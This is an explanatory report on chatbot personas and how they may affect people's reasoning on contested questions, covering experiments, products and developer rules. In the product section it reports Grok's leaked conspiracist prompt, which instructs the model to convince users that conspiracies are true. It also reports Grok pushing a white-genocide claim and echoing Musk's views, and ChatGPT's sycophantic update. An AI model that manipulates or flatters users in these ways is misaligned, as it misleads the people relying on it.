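# Assigned Characters in Chatbots and How People Reason About Contested Questions

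## What assigned characters are and how changes in reasoning are measured

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An assigned character is a name, role, personality, identity or viewpoint that someone tells the chatbot to adopt, such as a candid friend, a sceptic, a doctor or a supporter of one party. Some products let users choose from several characters. It is an open question whether discussing a disputed issue with one character rather than another changes what a person thinks afterwards.

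Researchers usually call an assigned character a persona, but they also use that word for a profile of the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the model takes on a persona, from personalization, in which the model adapts to the user's persona. Only role-playing involves an assigned character. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) divides personas into three types: demographic (a typical Republican, say), character (a figure from a novel) and individualized (based on one particular person). The political experiments mostly use something like the demographic type.

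Developers usually create a character with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. An invented example:

> You are Ray, a retired bus driver and a lifelong Republican. Speak bluntly and keep your answers short. You think cities should not charge drivers to enter downtown. Argue for that view whenever the subject comes up.

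Without such a prompt, the user talks to the default assistant, which is shaped by training and is not neutral. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a model two-option questions along with a user's stated view. With no character prompt, the model sided with the user 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, where 50% would have meant no lean towards the user. An experiment that compares Ray with the default assistant is therefore comparing two characters.

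### Stance, manner and identity label

Ray's prompt gives him a stance (his position on the question under discussion), a manner (blunt and brief), and an identity label (who he is supposed to be, a Republican and retired bus driver). A developer could change any one of these without changing the others, for example by making Ray gentle, or by making him a Democrat, while he still opposes the charge.

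The parts of a character tend to vary together, and many of the disputes about characters come from studies that changed several parts at once. Naveed and Fain compared an "objective" character with two sycophantic ones (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement). They instructed the objective character to correct users directly and avoid unnecessary praise, and the sycophantic characters to agree with users and be warm. Participants rated the objective character as less respectful, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the disagreement or the tone caused this.

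A cleaner design crosses two parts of a character, so that every combination occurs. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) crossed manner with stance. In that study, 1,000 people in the UK talked with an extroverted or an introverted assistant that either supported or criticised a proposal. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) crossed identity label with stance. Its 1,983 American participants met a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other party, and that agreed or disagreed with them. A study can also change only what people believe about the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) kept the instructions to ChatGPT the same for everyone and told some participants beforehand that it was biased against their party.

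Even these designs don't fully separate a character's label from its arguments. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the prompt instructed the chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party but scripted no positions, so the model chose positions to fit the label. A label that people read before the chat can also change the arguments they meet during it, because it can change what they write. The participants whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned most strongly wrote more and argued more, so the chatbot was replying to different messages.

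### Contested questions, and what counts as reasoning

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of values, uncertain evidence or both. Researchers pick such questions by fairly rough means. Naveed and Fain wanted topics that need no special knowledge and on which people "could reasonably agree or disagree", and chose content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics. Eder and colleagues started from a pool of debate topics that crowd-workers had already screened for uniform agreement, and kept those on which opinions varied but were not entrenched. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead chose economic beliefs that run against the consensus among academic economists, such as the supposed benefits of rent control, and could therefore say in which direction people ought to move.

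A contested question has no such answer key. If Ray moves someone six points, a researcher cannot tell from the number alone whether that person reasoned well or badly. One person may keep the same opinion but now understand the best objection to it, while another may switch sides merely out of deference. "Reasoning" therefore has to cover more than the final opinion. The six relevant outcomes are opinion, confidence, attention to opposing views, quality of justification, views of other groups, and checking of sources.

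Opinion is the easiest to record. People rate their agreement with one or more statements, on five points or on a scale from 0 to 100. Eder and colleagues used four statements per topic and worded some of them in reverse, so that a habit of ticking "agree" would not be mistaken for an opinion. Measuring confidence takes one further question, and confidence can fall while the opinion stays the same. People's own reports of whether a chatbot persuaded them are unreliable. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, participants found a chatbot more persuasive when it shared their view, but changed their opinions more when it did not.

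Researchers usually measure attention to opposing views by self-report. Naveed and Fain asked participants whether the chatbot had encouraged them to consider viewpoints other than their own, which measures their impression rather than what they considered. Transcripts provide firmer evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare participants' transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative one, then turned about thirty comparisons per transcript into a score.

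The quality of a justification is harder to measure. Kim and colleagues built an index from seven features of what participants wrote: gratitude, hedging, questions, toxicity, responsiveness, elaboration, and positive or negative tone. The index is a reasonable measure of civil engagement, but none of its features measures whether a reason supports its conclusion, so a bad argument would score well if it were polite and long.

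Researchers usually measure views of other groups with a "feeling thermometer", a rating of warmth from 0 to 100. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants' ratings began at 74.1 for their own party and 26.6 for the other, a gap of 47.5. When the chatbot agreed with participants, the gap after the talk was 5.3 points smaller if the chatbot was from the other party than if it was from their own. The researchers detected no matching change in opinions on the issue, so measuring only opinions would have missed the effect.

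The usual experiment leaves little room for participants to check sources. Naveed and Fain told participants not to use search engines or other AI tools. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate the chatbot's influence, but it also prevents participants from looking up doubtful claims, which is part of good reasoning. A few researchers do measure behaviour as well as ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, records whether people signed a real petition.

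### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of the standard kind, with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

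Suppose Ray argues against the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter downtown". People who talk with Ray start at 70 on average and finish at 64, while the control group starts at 70 and finishes at 69. Ray's group would probably have dropped by about one point anyway, because people answer a little differently the second time or have had a few minutes to think. The effect is therefore 69 − 64 = 5 points. The groups can be compared this way because people are assigned to them at random, so with enough people the groups should differ at the start only by luck. A before-and-after figure with no control group can't separate the effect of the chat from other changes. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports a 4.3-point rise in warmth towards the other party among the same 500 people before and after a chat, so that figure includes any change that would have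 happened without the chat.

The meaning of the five points depends on what the control group did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* had control participants use the same chat interface to discuss a neutral subject such as recycling, which removes any effect of merely chatting with a machine. But Ray's five points still combine the effect of his arguments with that of his character, including his bluntness and his party. To separate the two, the experiment needs a third group that hears the same arguments from the default assistant. If that group goes from 70 to 65, Ray's arguments account for four points and his character for one.

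*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used a control of this stricter kind. All 1,500 participants talked with the same persuasive chatbot, and only the on-screen information about it differed. The control group's ratings moved by 12.6 points, which would be very surprising if that group had not had a persuasive chat. Two studies that both report "the effect relative to control" can therefore be measuring quite different quantities.

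Dropout and the limits of the rating scale can both distort measured changes in opinion. If Ray's rudeness drives away people who disagree with him, those who stay will look more persuaded than they are. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the losses were uneven. They re-ran the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their first opinion, and the main results held. The scale limits measurement because a person who starts at 98 has almost no room to move up. The same researchers therefore chose statements with moderate initial support for their first set of issues.

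### Three ways to score the same change

Once the ratings are in, someone has to decide what counts as movement. There are at least three options. Here are three invented people who each talked with Ray, who opposes the charge:

| Rating before | Rating after | Towards Ray | Towards the statement | Away from the midpoint (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 64 | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| 40 | 34 | +6 | −6 | +6 |
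| 55 | 45 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The first two people shifted by the same amount in the same direction, but the midpoint score records one as becoming more moderate and the other as becoming more extreme. If half the sample resembled the first person and half resembled the second, the average change in that score would be exactly zero. A researcher could then truthfully report that Ray did not polarize people on average, and a reader could wrongly conclude that he changed nobody's mind.

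The third person changed sides and still scores zero, because 45 is as far from 50 as 55 is. Kim and colleagues measure movement away from the midpoint in the direction of each person's starting side, so this person scores −10 on their formula. Their participants rated a summary of their own position, so most presumably began well above 50. For those people, moving away from the midpoint means agreeing more with the statement. Eder and colleagues score movement towards the side they assigned to the chatbot, which is the natural choice for measuring persuasion.

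The choice of measure matters with real data too. Naveed and Fain counted how often people changed their rating at all, and the four characters had similar rates, between 35.7% and 38.9% of discussions. They also scored movement towards the statement. On that measure, the objective character differed from the default assistant by −0.36 on a five-point scale, with an interval that excluded zero, because its users drifted towards disagreement with the statements. People also ended up further from neutral after 19.0% of discussions with the objective character, compared with 28.3% with the default. The same experiment can therefore fairly be described as showing that the character made no difference to how often people changed their minds, or that it changed which way they moved.

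### Intervals and null results

Any estimate from a sample depends partly on chance. A confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided all the assumptions behind the calculation held. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this does not mean one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect.

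The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of people. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, close to the spread that Kim and colleagues found in warmth towards the other party. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/n), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 50 people per group, the standard error is 5, so an estimate of 5 points has an interval from about −5 to 15. Because that interval includes zero, the result is conventionally called "not significant". If the real effect were five points, roughly five out of six studies of this size would fail to detect it. With 800 people per group, the same estimate would have an interval from about 2.5 to 7.5.

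Ray's personal contribution was one point. On the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 10,000 people per group. Adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of the spread and often lowers that number a lot, but it remains large. A modest experiment that reports that a character "had no effect" may therefore have missed an effect of this size.

It also explains some apparent contradictions. The same statistical guide describes two trials that both find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The first result is not significant (p = 0.13) and the second clearly is (p = 0.003). A reader who sorts studies by whether they found an effect would say the trials conflict, even though they found the same difference.

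Naveed and Fain's finding on how often opinions changed needs this kind of caution. They divided 200 participants among four characters, which gave about 150 discussions per character. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference between two characters extends about 11 percentage points either way. It should be somewhat wider, because each person contributed about three discussions. Their data therefore cannot rule out a fairly large difference between characters.

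In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. They do if a 90% interval lies wholly inside the chosen bounds. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran this test on a label telling people that they were talking with an AI, with bounds of 3.7 points in either direction. The label made a difference of 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect on persuasion was small, but not that it was zero. The interval also includes an effect of one point, the size Ray found.

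## Chatbots in use that offer several characters

In an experiment, a researcher writes the character and assigns it to people at random. In a commercial product, the company, a stranger or the person chatting may write the character, and people usually pick one they like. Because users of a sarcastic assistant have usually chosen it, comparing their opinions with everyone else's would reveal little about the effect of sarcasm. The products do show which characters are available to people, from an assistant with a different tone to a character with firm beliefs of its own.

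### Menus of tone

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a "Base style and tone" menu. OpenAI's help page about personalities lists a Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. An earlier list, in Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now*, also included "Nerdy", which OpenAI no longer lists. The user's choice applies to every chat, including old ones. Users can also turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji up or down with separate controls, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

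According to OpenAI, a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. That is mostly right, but in OpenAI's own sample answers, personality also affects some of the content. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Cynical answers "yes, technically" and Candid answers "not really", though both then describe a clever animal that will never play tennis. The answers differ more when a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. Professional tells them they probably are, while Efficient replies that one hour of silence supports no conclusion. In the answers about whether ants farm fungi, only Quirky adds that they were doing it while dinosaurs were alive, which is doubtful because ant farming seems to have begun at roughly the time the dinosaurs died out.

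None of OpenAI's nine sample prompts concerns a contested question, but the trait descriptions give some idea of how the personalities might answer one. Friendly is supposed to bring out trade-offs and help users make their own decisions, whereas Efficient is supposed to give a direct answer and then brief reasons. If the model follows those descriptions, a person asking about rent control would get considerations from Friendly and something closer to a verdict from Efficient, even if neither personality leaned to one side.

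OpenAI describes the traits to users but does not show the underlying instructions alongside them. Users can also write custom instructions. These, or a memory saved from an earlier chat, can override the chosen personality. No personality in the menu resembles Ray, the bus driver who opposes the downtown charge, but a user could paste his whole prompt into the custom instructions.

Microsoft has changed the choices in its Copilot assistant several times. In 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat, users could pick a Creative, Balanced or Precise style, and Microsoft later dropped all three. In October 2025 it added an animated face called Mico and a style called Real Talk, which it designed to challenge users' assumptions. On a contested question, Real Talk would affect the chatbot's stance as well as its manner, because it would tend to argue against whichever side the user takes.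 A sycophantic character's stance also depends on the user's, but it agrees with the user instead.

### Grok's conspiracist

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has "companions", which are characters with names and faces. xAI writes the companions, and users choose which one to talk to. In 2025 Social Media Today listed four: a flirtatious anime character called Ani, a male counterpart called Valentine, and a badly behaved panda in two versions, Rudy and Bad Rudy.

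In August 2025, Grok's website was exposing the instructions xAI had written for many of its characters, including a doctor and a therapist, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One set began by giving the model an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and continued, "You are a crazy conspiracist." The character was supposed to spend its time on the message board 4chan and on conspiracy videos, be suspicious of everything, and keep people engaged with follow-up questions. 404 Media also described an explicit instruction to convince users that conspiracy theories are true, such as the theory that a secret global cabal rules the world.

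Those instructions include all three parts of a character. The wild voice is the manner, "conspiracist" is the identity label, and the stance comes from a line telling the model that most people would call it a lunatic, "but you sincerely believe you are correct." With that line, xAI made the character a sincere believer rather than a comedian, though many users would presumably still take it as a joke.

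It is less clear who could talk to this character. Social Media Today described it as still in development, as did MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, which called the exposed characters prototypes. But Grok's voice mode had offered a "conspiracy" personality since February 2025, so people could already talk to a similar character, though its prompt may have been worded differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, listed the exposure in its register of AI incidents. Its entry, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), concludes that the prompts show deliberate design choices, which is hard to dispute.

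xAI has also changed the stance of Grok's default assistant. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. xAI more or less confirmed that somebody had altered the system prompt to make Grok take the claim seriously, as Platformer reported in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Two months later the company added an instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line within days. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, pointed out that models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An instruction of one sentence can therefore shift far more than its author had in mind.

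The programmer Simon Willison recorded another fault from the same month. When users asked Grok what it thought, the model would search for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic and align its answer with that. xAI responded by adding an instruction to analyze topics independently and published the change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone could therefore read that part of the default assistant's instructions, whereas the companions' instructions became public only through a leak.

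### Characters written by other users

Users create most of the characters on Character.AI. The creator gives a character a name, a greeting and a longer definition, and decides whether other people can read the definition. A character can be a hero from a novel, a therapist or a sitting president, with whatever opinions the creator writes in. The site has long displayed a notice advising users to treat everything a character says as fiction.

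Many Character.AI users formed close friendships and romantic attachments with characters, and many of those users were children. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely linked to his romantic relationship with a character. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in early 2026 it settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

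Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer, after a judge made the disclosure a condition of the bid. The bid is worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and other intellectual property. Disney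 had earlier wanted its own characters taken off the site, according to the headline of Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The best available measure of Character.AI's size comes from the same proceedings. The News International reports 21 million user accounts. The state attorneys general, 42 of whom tried to block the sale, report more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts to the buyer, so if the attorneys general's figures are right, the buyer will receive about 19 million. Many accounts may be dormant, so the number of people who regularly talk with a character is probably much smaller.

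The company promises everyone else uninterrupted access to their characters and chat histories. The buyer also gets the models that produce the characters' replies. If the buyer changes a model, a character could start to answer differently while keeping its name and its chat history with a user, and the user would have no obvious way to tell.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried company-made characters first. In 2023 it launched more than two dozen, some with the faces of celebrities. Tom Brady, for example, let Meta use his face for a sports debater called Bru. Meta withdrew the celebrity characters the next year and opened AI Studio, where users in the United States could make their own characters. Creators can set a character's personality and opinions much as they can on Character.AI, within Meta's content rules. Other users see a profile of the character but not its full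 instructions. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

### Imitations of real and religious figures

A chatbot that imitates a known person is expected to express that person's views, since people already know roughly what they were, but it does not always do so. Historical Figures Chat, an app released in January 2023 with about 20,000 characters, included Heinrich Himmler, one of the chief organisers of the Holocaust. Its Himmler expressed regret for what he had done, probably because the model's training against hateful speech affected its answers more than the assigned character did. A pupil who trusted this polite character would have learned something false about Himmler.

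Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI priest called Father Justin in April 2024. Users objected to a machine posing as a priest, particularly after it reportedly approved of baptism with a sports drink. Within days the group removed the title and clerical collar and presented the character as Justin, a lay theologian. Its purpose was still to explain Catholic doctrine. The change resembles experiments in which researchers vary a chatbot's identity label, but nobody randomly assigned users to the priest or the layman and measured which they believed.

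Some chatbots have also imitated politicians. In January 2024, supporters of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, put up a chatbot that spoke as Phillips and disclosed that it was an AI. A start-up called Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi for breaking rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent.

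| Product | Who chooses the character | What the character changes | Instructions open to users | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT personalities | The user, from OpenAI's menu | Manner, with some effect on emphasis | Descriptions of traits only | Same rules as the default assistant |
| Copilot's Real Talk (2025) | The user | Manner; its stance may oppose the user's | A short description | Microsoft's general limits, which blocked many election questions in 2024 |
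| Grok's characters (2025) | The user, from xAI's list | Manner, identity label and sometimes stance | Only because of the leak | xAI told the conspiracist to believe its theories |
| Character.AI | The user, mostly from other users' creations | Any part | If the creator allows it | Up to the creator, within site rules |
| Meta's AI characters | The user, mostly from other users' creations | Any part | A profile only | Up to the creator, within Meta's rules |
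| Imitations of known figures | The operator, or the user from a list | Identity label and usually stance | Usually not | Views that fit the figure, in principle |

These products mostly offer one character at a time, unlike research tools such as CivicChats, which exist to help people weigh opposing views.

### How often people assign a character themselves

Anyone can type "act as an economist" into an ordinary chatbot, and advice on prompting often recommends it, but very few people seem to do so when they want information. The best evidence comes from *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025). In November 2024, Xue, Oh and colleagues asked 937 American adults to research one of six topics with ChatGPT, three of them controversial, and to exchange at least five messages with it. The participants then shared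 links to their chats, of which 747 were usable.

Five of those 747 people, or 0.7% (95% interval about 0.3% to 1.6%), gave ChatGPT a persona. One asked it to act like an economics expert and set out the pros and cons of American immigration policy. Requests about style were much more common, with 46 people asking for a different tone or way of writing. Another 54 asked for references. Altogether, 19.1% used at least one of the eight prompting strategies studied, and these people tended to be more educated and to lean Democratic. Five people are too few to tell whether that also holds for those who assign personas.

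The count depends on what qualifies as a persona. One participant asked ChatGPT to take the perspective of someone against immigration, which comes very close to assigning a character with a stance. ChatGPT labelled the 4,154 prompts, and three trained people checked its labels on 884 of them. Overall agreement was high, with a weighted F1 score of 0.903, where 1 is perfect, but this score gives most weight to the common labels. Only eight prompts in all carried the persona label, so the checked portion probably contained about two of them. The true rate could be two or three times higher without much affecting the score, and assigning a persona would still be rare.

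A more serious limitation is that the study predates OpenAI's menu of personalities. Participants had to type out a persona, which is much more work than choosing one from a menu. The menu may not have changed habits much, however. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, maintains that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings, though this is a columnist's impression, unsupported by any figures. The study also set people a research task, so its findings may not apply to people who open Character.AI specifically to talk to a character.

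Taken with the 21 million accounts, the study suggests that most people who talk with an assigned character picked it from a list or came across it because a company put it there, and that few wrote it themselves. The choices of companies and other creators therefore matter more than users' skill at prompting.

### What developers' rules allow

Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave, whatever character the model plays. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a disputed matter fairly, and never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI also prohibits the model from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Developers who build on the model may give it a persona with its own name and tone.

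Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. Claude is meant to give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. A business that builds on Claude can change some of these defaults and give Claude another name and personality. The business cannot use the persona to make Claude abandon its principles or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Some laws on chatbots also forbid that denial. These terms would probably allow Ray. He could argue bluntly against the downtown charge, but he would have to drop the bus driver's life story if a user sincerely asked whether he was human.

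Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026, intended to guide the development of its own models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft is mainly about human control. It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The code also takes priority over individual users' preferences, as Syzov (2026) noted in a Ukrainian article on the draft, so a user could not switch it off by choosing a character. However, the code covers the models Microsoft makes but not those it hosts for other companies, according to Hennis (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Two characters with identical prompts on Microsoft's cloud could therefore come under different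 rules if they run on different models.

The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred customers from building companion chatbots and from creating personas of specific people without explicit consent. Microsoft has since merged its separate customer codes into a single code for its enterprise AI services.

Grok shows the clearest gap between a developer's rules and its product. In the published prompt for the version that answers posts on X, xAI told the model to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", according to an article reposted on techyes. Within months the instructions for Grok's conspiracist character were public, and they required the opposite of both. xAI could reply that a character is a performance and that the neutrality rule was for the default assistant, but this would not excuse the default assistant's own behaviour in May and July 2025.

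OpenAI's Model Spec warned against sycophancy, yet in April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules like the Model Spec. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time, though both models are now old. Scores also varied between the rules most relevant to contested questions. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

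## Three views of what a character does to its user

Researchers and designers disagree about what a character does to the person who talks with it. Some believe that characters shape people's thinking, because people respond to a chatbot much as they would to another person. Others think the character matters little and that arguments account for nearly all of the persuasion. A third group is more concerned about people hearing only one character than about which one they hear, and wants chatbots to present several together. Many researchers would accept part of each view, but in their pure forms the views lead to different predictions.

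### Characters shape thinking

This view rests on a theory from the 1990s called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University repeated experiments on how people treat each other, but replaced one of the people with a computer. In the best-known one, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who evaluated the tutor on that same computer rated it more favourably than students who used another computer in a different room, as if to be polite to it. Nass and Reeves concluded that people automatically apply social rules to machines. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in these experiments also applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own team, while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

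If the theory is right, knowing that Ray is software makes little difference, and users still react to him partly as a retired bus driver. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* makes the more cautious claim that telling people a source is an AI leaves its human-like features in place but may change how they interpret them. Either way, research on how people persuade each other should apply to Ray to some extent, and it gives several reasons to expect his character to matter.

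One view concerns source credibility, which psychologists usually divide into expertise and trustworthiness. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and varied only the supposed source. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More students moved towards the article's position when the source was credible. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. By analogy, Ray's years of driving could make his claims about traffic more believable at first, and the advantage could fade as users forget who made them.

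Another is similarity-attraction, the tendency to like people who resemble us. Donn Byrne studied it in the 1960s by having people fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and then read one that a stranger had supposedly completed. Byrne had invented the stranger's answers to match a chosen share of the participant's own. The larger the share, the more participants liked the stranger.

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues looked for the same effect with computers. They paired 48 people, some dominant and some submissive by a standard personality test, with a computer that had one manner or the other. The dominant computer gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one asked questions, expressed little confidence and went second. Both gave the same underlying information. People judged the computer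 more competent when its personality matched their own, and were also more satisfied with their own performance. Manner therefore affected judgements of competence, a large part of credibility. But these were only ratings, and they do not show that anyone followed a matching computer's advice more often. Nass and Lee later found a similar preference with synthetic voices, as extroverts and introverts each thought better of book reviews in a voice that matched their own personality.

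Warmth is supposed to work by making people less guarded. People argue back less when they believe a speaker means well, and a companion that is always kind encourages that belief. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that people now use chatbots for everyday learning and searching, where they may know too little to decide whether to trust an answer. People in that position have to judge the answer mostly by the character.

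The underlying theory is in some doubt. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the tutoring experiment with 132 people, compared with only 20 in the original. In the original, students gave the computer an average rating of 5.6 when they rated it on that same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect has disappeared among adults under 30 but persists among older ones, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Perhaps people keep the habits they formed when computers were new.

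This weakens the case for characters less than it might seem, because Heyselaar's computer, like the original, called itself "this computer" and avoided the word "I", whereas Ray has a name and a life story. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) also treats the theory's core assumption as valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* provides the broadest evidence, pooling 142 papers on text chatbots with 41,642 participants, and finds a small overall effect. So people probably do respond socially to chatbots, but less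 strongly than Nass and Reeves would have expected.

### Arguments do the work

On the opposing view, Ray's character changes only the style in which he presents an argument. Suppose he tells a woman that the downtown charge would fall on cleaners who finish work after the last bus. If she had not thought of that, she may change her mind, and she would have as much reason to do so if the default assistant had told her. Ray's bluntness may make her smile or wince, but it is not a reason to oppose the charge.

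Ray's biography gives the user no useful information either. A real bus driver's opinion of downtown traffic deserves some weight because he has sat in it. Ray has not, and the same model could play a keen cyclist a minute later. A sensible user should ignore the life story and consider the argument, and people who hold this view think most users more or less do. They also point out that a model, unlike a leaflet, can produce a relevant fact for whatever doubt the user has just typed. Hackenburg and Ibrahim's partisan role-play experiment is one direct test of whether the assigned character adds anything.

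The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, is a theory of when people attend to arguments and when they attend to the source. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message, for example by looking for flaws or comparing them with what one already knows. People elaborate more when the issue affects them and when they have the time and knowledge to follow the arguments. Their opinions then depend mainly on how good the arguments are, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. People who elaborate little take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise or likeability, or the number of arguments. The routes are two ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere in between.

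Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 on students who heard a proposal for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and their source, which was either an expert commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

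The model therefore predicts that someone who drives downtown every day will weigh Ray's arguments, while someone with no car and no interest in the city is more likely to decide that a bus driver would know. Opinions people reach by thinking should also last longer and better withstand later criticism. Argyle and colleagues have since used chatbots to test whether more elaboration increases persuasion.

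The model is consistent with characters affecting careful thinkers. Petty and Cacioppo allow that a source can influence how much people think, perhaps because an unexpected speaker catches their attention. When the evidence is ambiguous, a trusted source can also influence how a careful listener interprets it. Contested questions often involve ambiguous evidence, so a character may have quite a lot of influence even on people who are trying hard.

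Better support for the view comes from cases in which people like a character but don't change what they do. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment by Ruijten in which people ranked restaurants with help from an interactive system. Dominant people preferred a dominant system and submissive people preferred a submissive one, but the match did not make the system more persuasive.

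In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The overall personality changed how people felt and what they thought of the chatbot, but not their decisions about donating. Personality might still affect donations indirectly, because trust and perceived competence did predict them. But people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and yet tended to give more after talking with them, which doesn't easily fit that explanation.

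### The single voice is the problem

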